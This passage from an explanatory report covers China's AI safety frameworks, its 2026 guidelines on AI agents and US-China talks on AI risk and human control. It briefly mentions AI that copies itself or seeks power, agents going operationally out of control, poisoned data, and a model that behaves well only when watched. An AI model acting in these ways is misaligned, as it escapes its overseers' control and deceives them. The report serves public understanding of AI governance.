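| Keep AI under human control | Xi supports it | Guidelines on agents only |
| No AI that copies itself or seeks power | The frameworks list both as risks | None |
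| Early-warning thresholds | Early warning, without thresholds | None |
| A tenth or a third of research spending on safety | None known | None |
| Delay of dangerous models, especially open-weight ones | Xi encourages open source | None |

The two frameworks are guidance on which dangers developers should consider, and a company that ignored the passage on loss of control would not break any known law. Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from outsiders, according to AsiaOne, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a step Anthropic has advocated.

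In May 2026 the internet regulator and other bodies jointly issued more specific guidelines on AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to discover, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent, and to recover from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The risks listed include poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and "operational loss of control".

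These guidelines match Wu Hequan's worry about unreliable agents much more closely than Zeng's worry about superintelligence. An agent that deletes the wrong files is operationally out of control, and a person with a stop button can deal with it. Yao worries about a model that behaves well only when someone is watching, and the right to make the final decision gives little protection against that. The rules do require engineering work that would be useful in both cases, particularly making systems interruptible.

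A broader AI law is still some way off. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into AI legislation. Xiaomeng Lu describes China's existing requirements for the underlying models as modest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. These would be the first real constraints Chinese developers have faced because of concern about frontier risk.

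Xi has so far taken the opposite position to Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin on open models. Three months after they signed the London statement's call for delay, he told the Shanghai conference to "encourage open source". Schaefer sees a commercial and strategic motive, because cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

Beijing may still restrict such models for its own reasons. Arcesati mentions media reports of possible limits on foreign access to them, but cannot tell whether officials are worried about safety or about rivals acquiring Chinese know-how. A ban on publishing a model's weights would resemble what the London signatories wanted, but if its purpose were to keep the technology in China, Chinese companies could keep using the model without further tests.

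### The talks with the United States

In several statements, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in 2026 China and the United States began to do so. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, as Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They held the first dialogue in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue, which suggests that trade officials had more to do with it than scientists did.

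Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and says both leaders agreed to use it, but Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence".

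The incident channel is close to the joint emergency plans that Xue proposed to Senator Sanders's panel in April, but the Americans appear to have pushed hardest for it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel in talks before the summit, and that the US side had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Chinese scientists may have made Beijing more willing to accept the channel, but there is no sign that the proposal came from them.

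The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement became public, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman explained the talks more in terms of diplomacy than of dangerous models. He described them as integral to stable relations with Washington and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

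By mid-November neither government had announced a date for the next round, who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's public summary did not list them. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

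Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi had made the same point earlier at a conference. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

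The next day Bessent announced a more concrete result. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described does not restrict what developers can build, provided that a person gives the order.

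The United States and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chen Yixin had made nearly the same argument in September, with the countries reversed. As of early December, neither government appears to have reported that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
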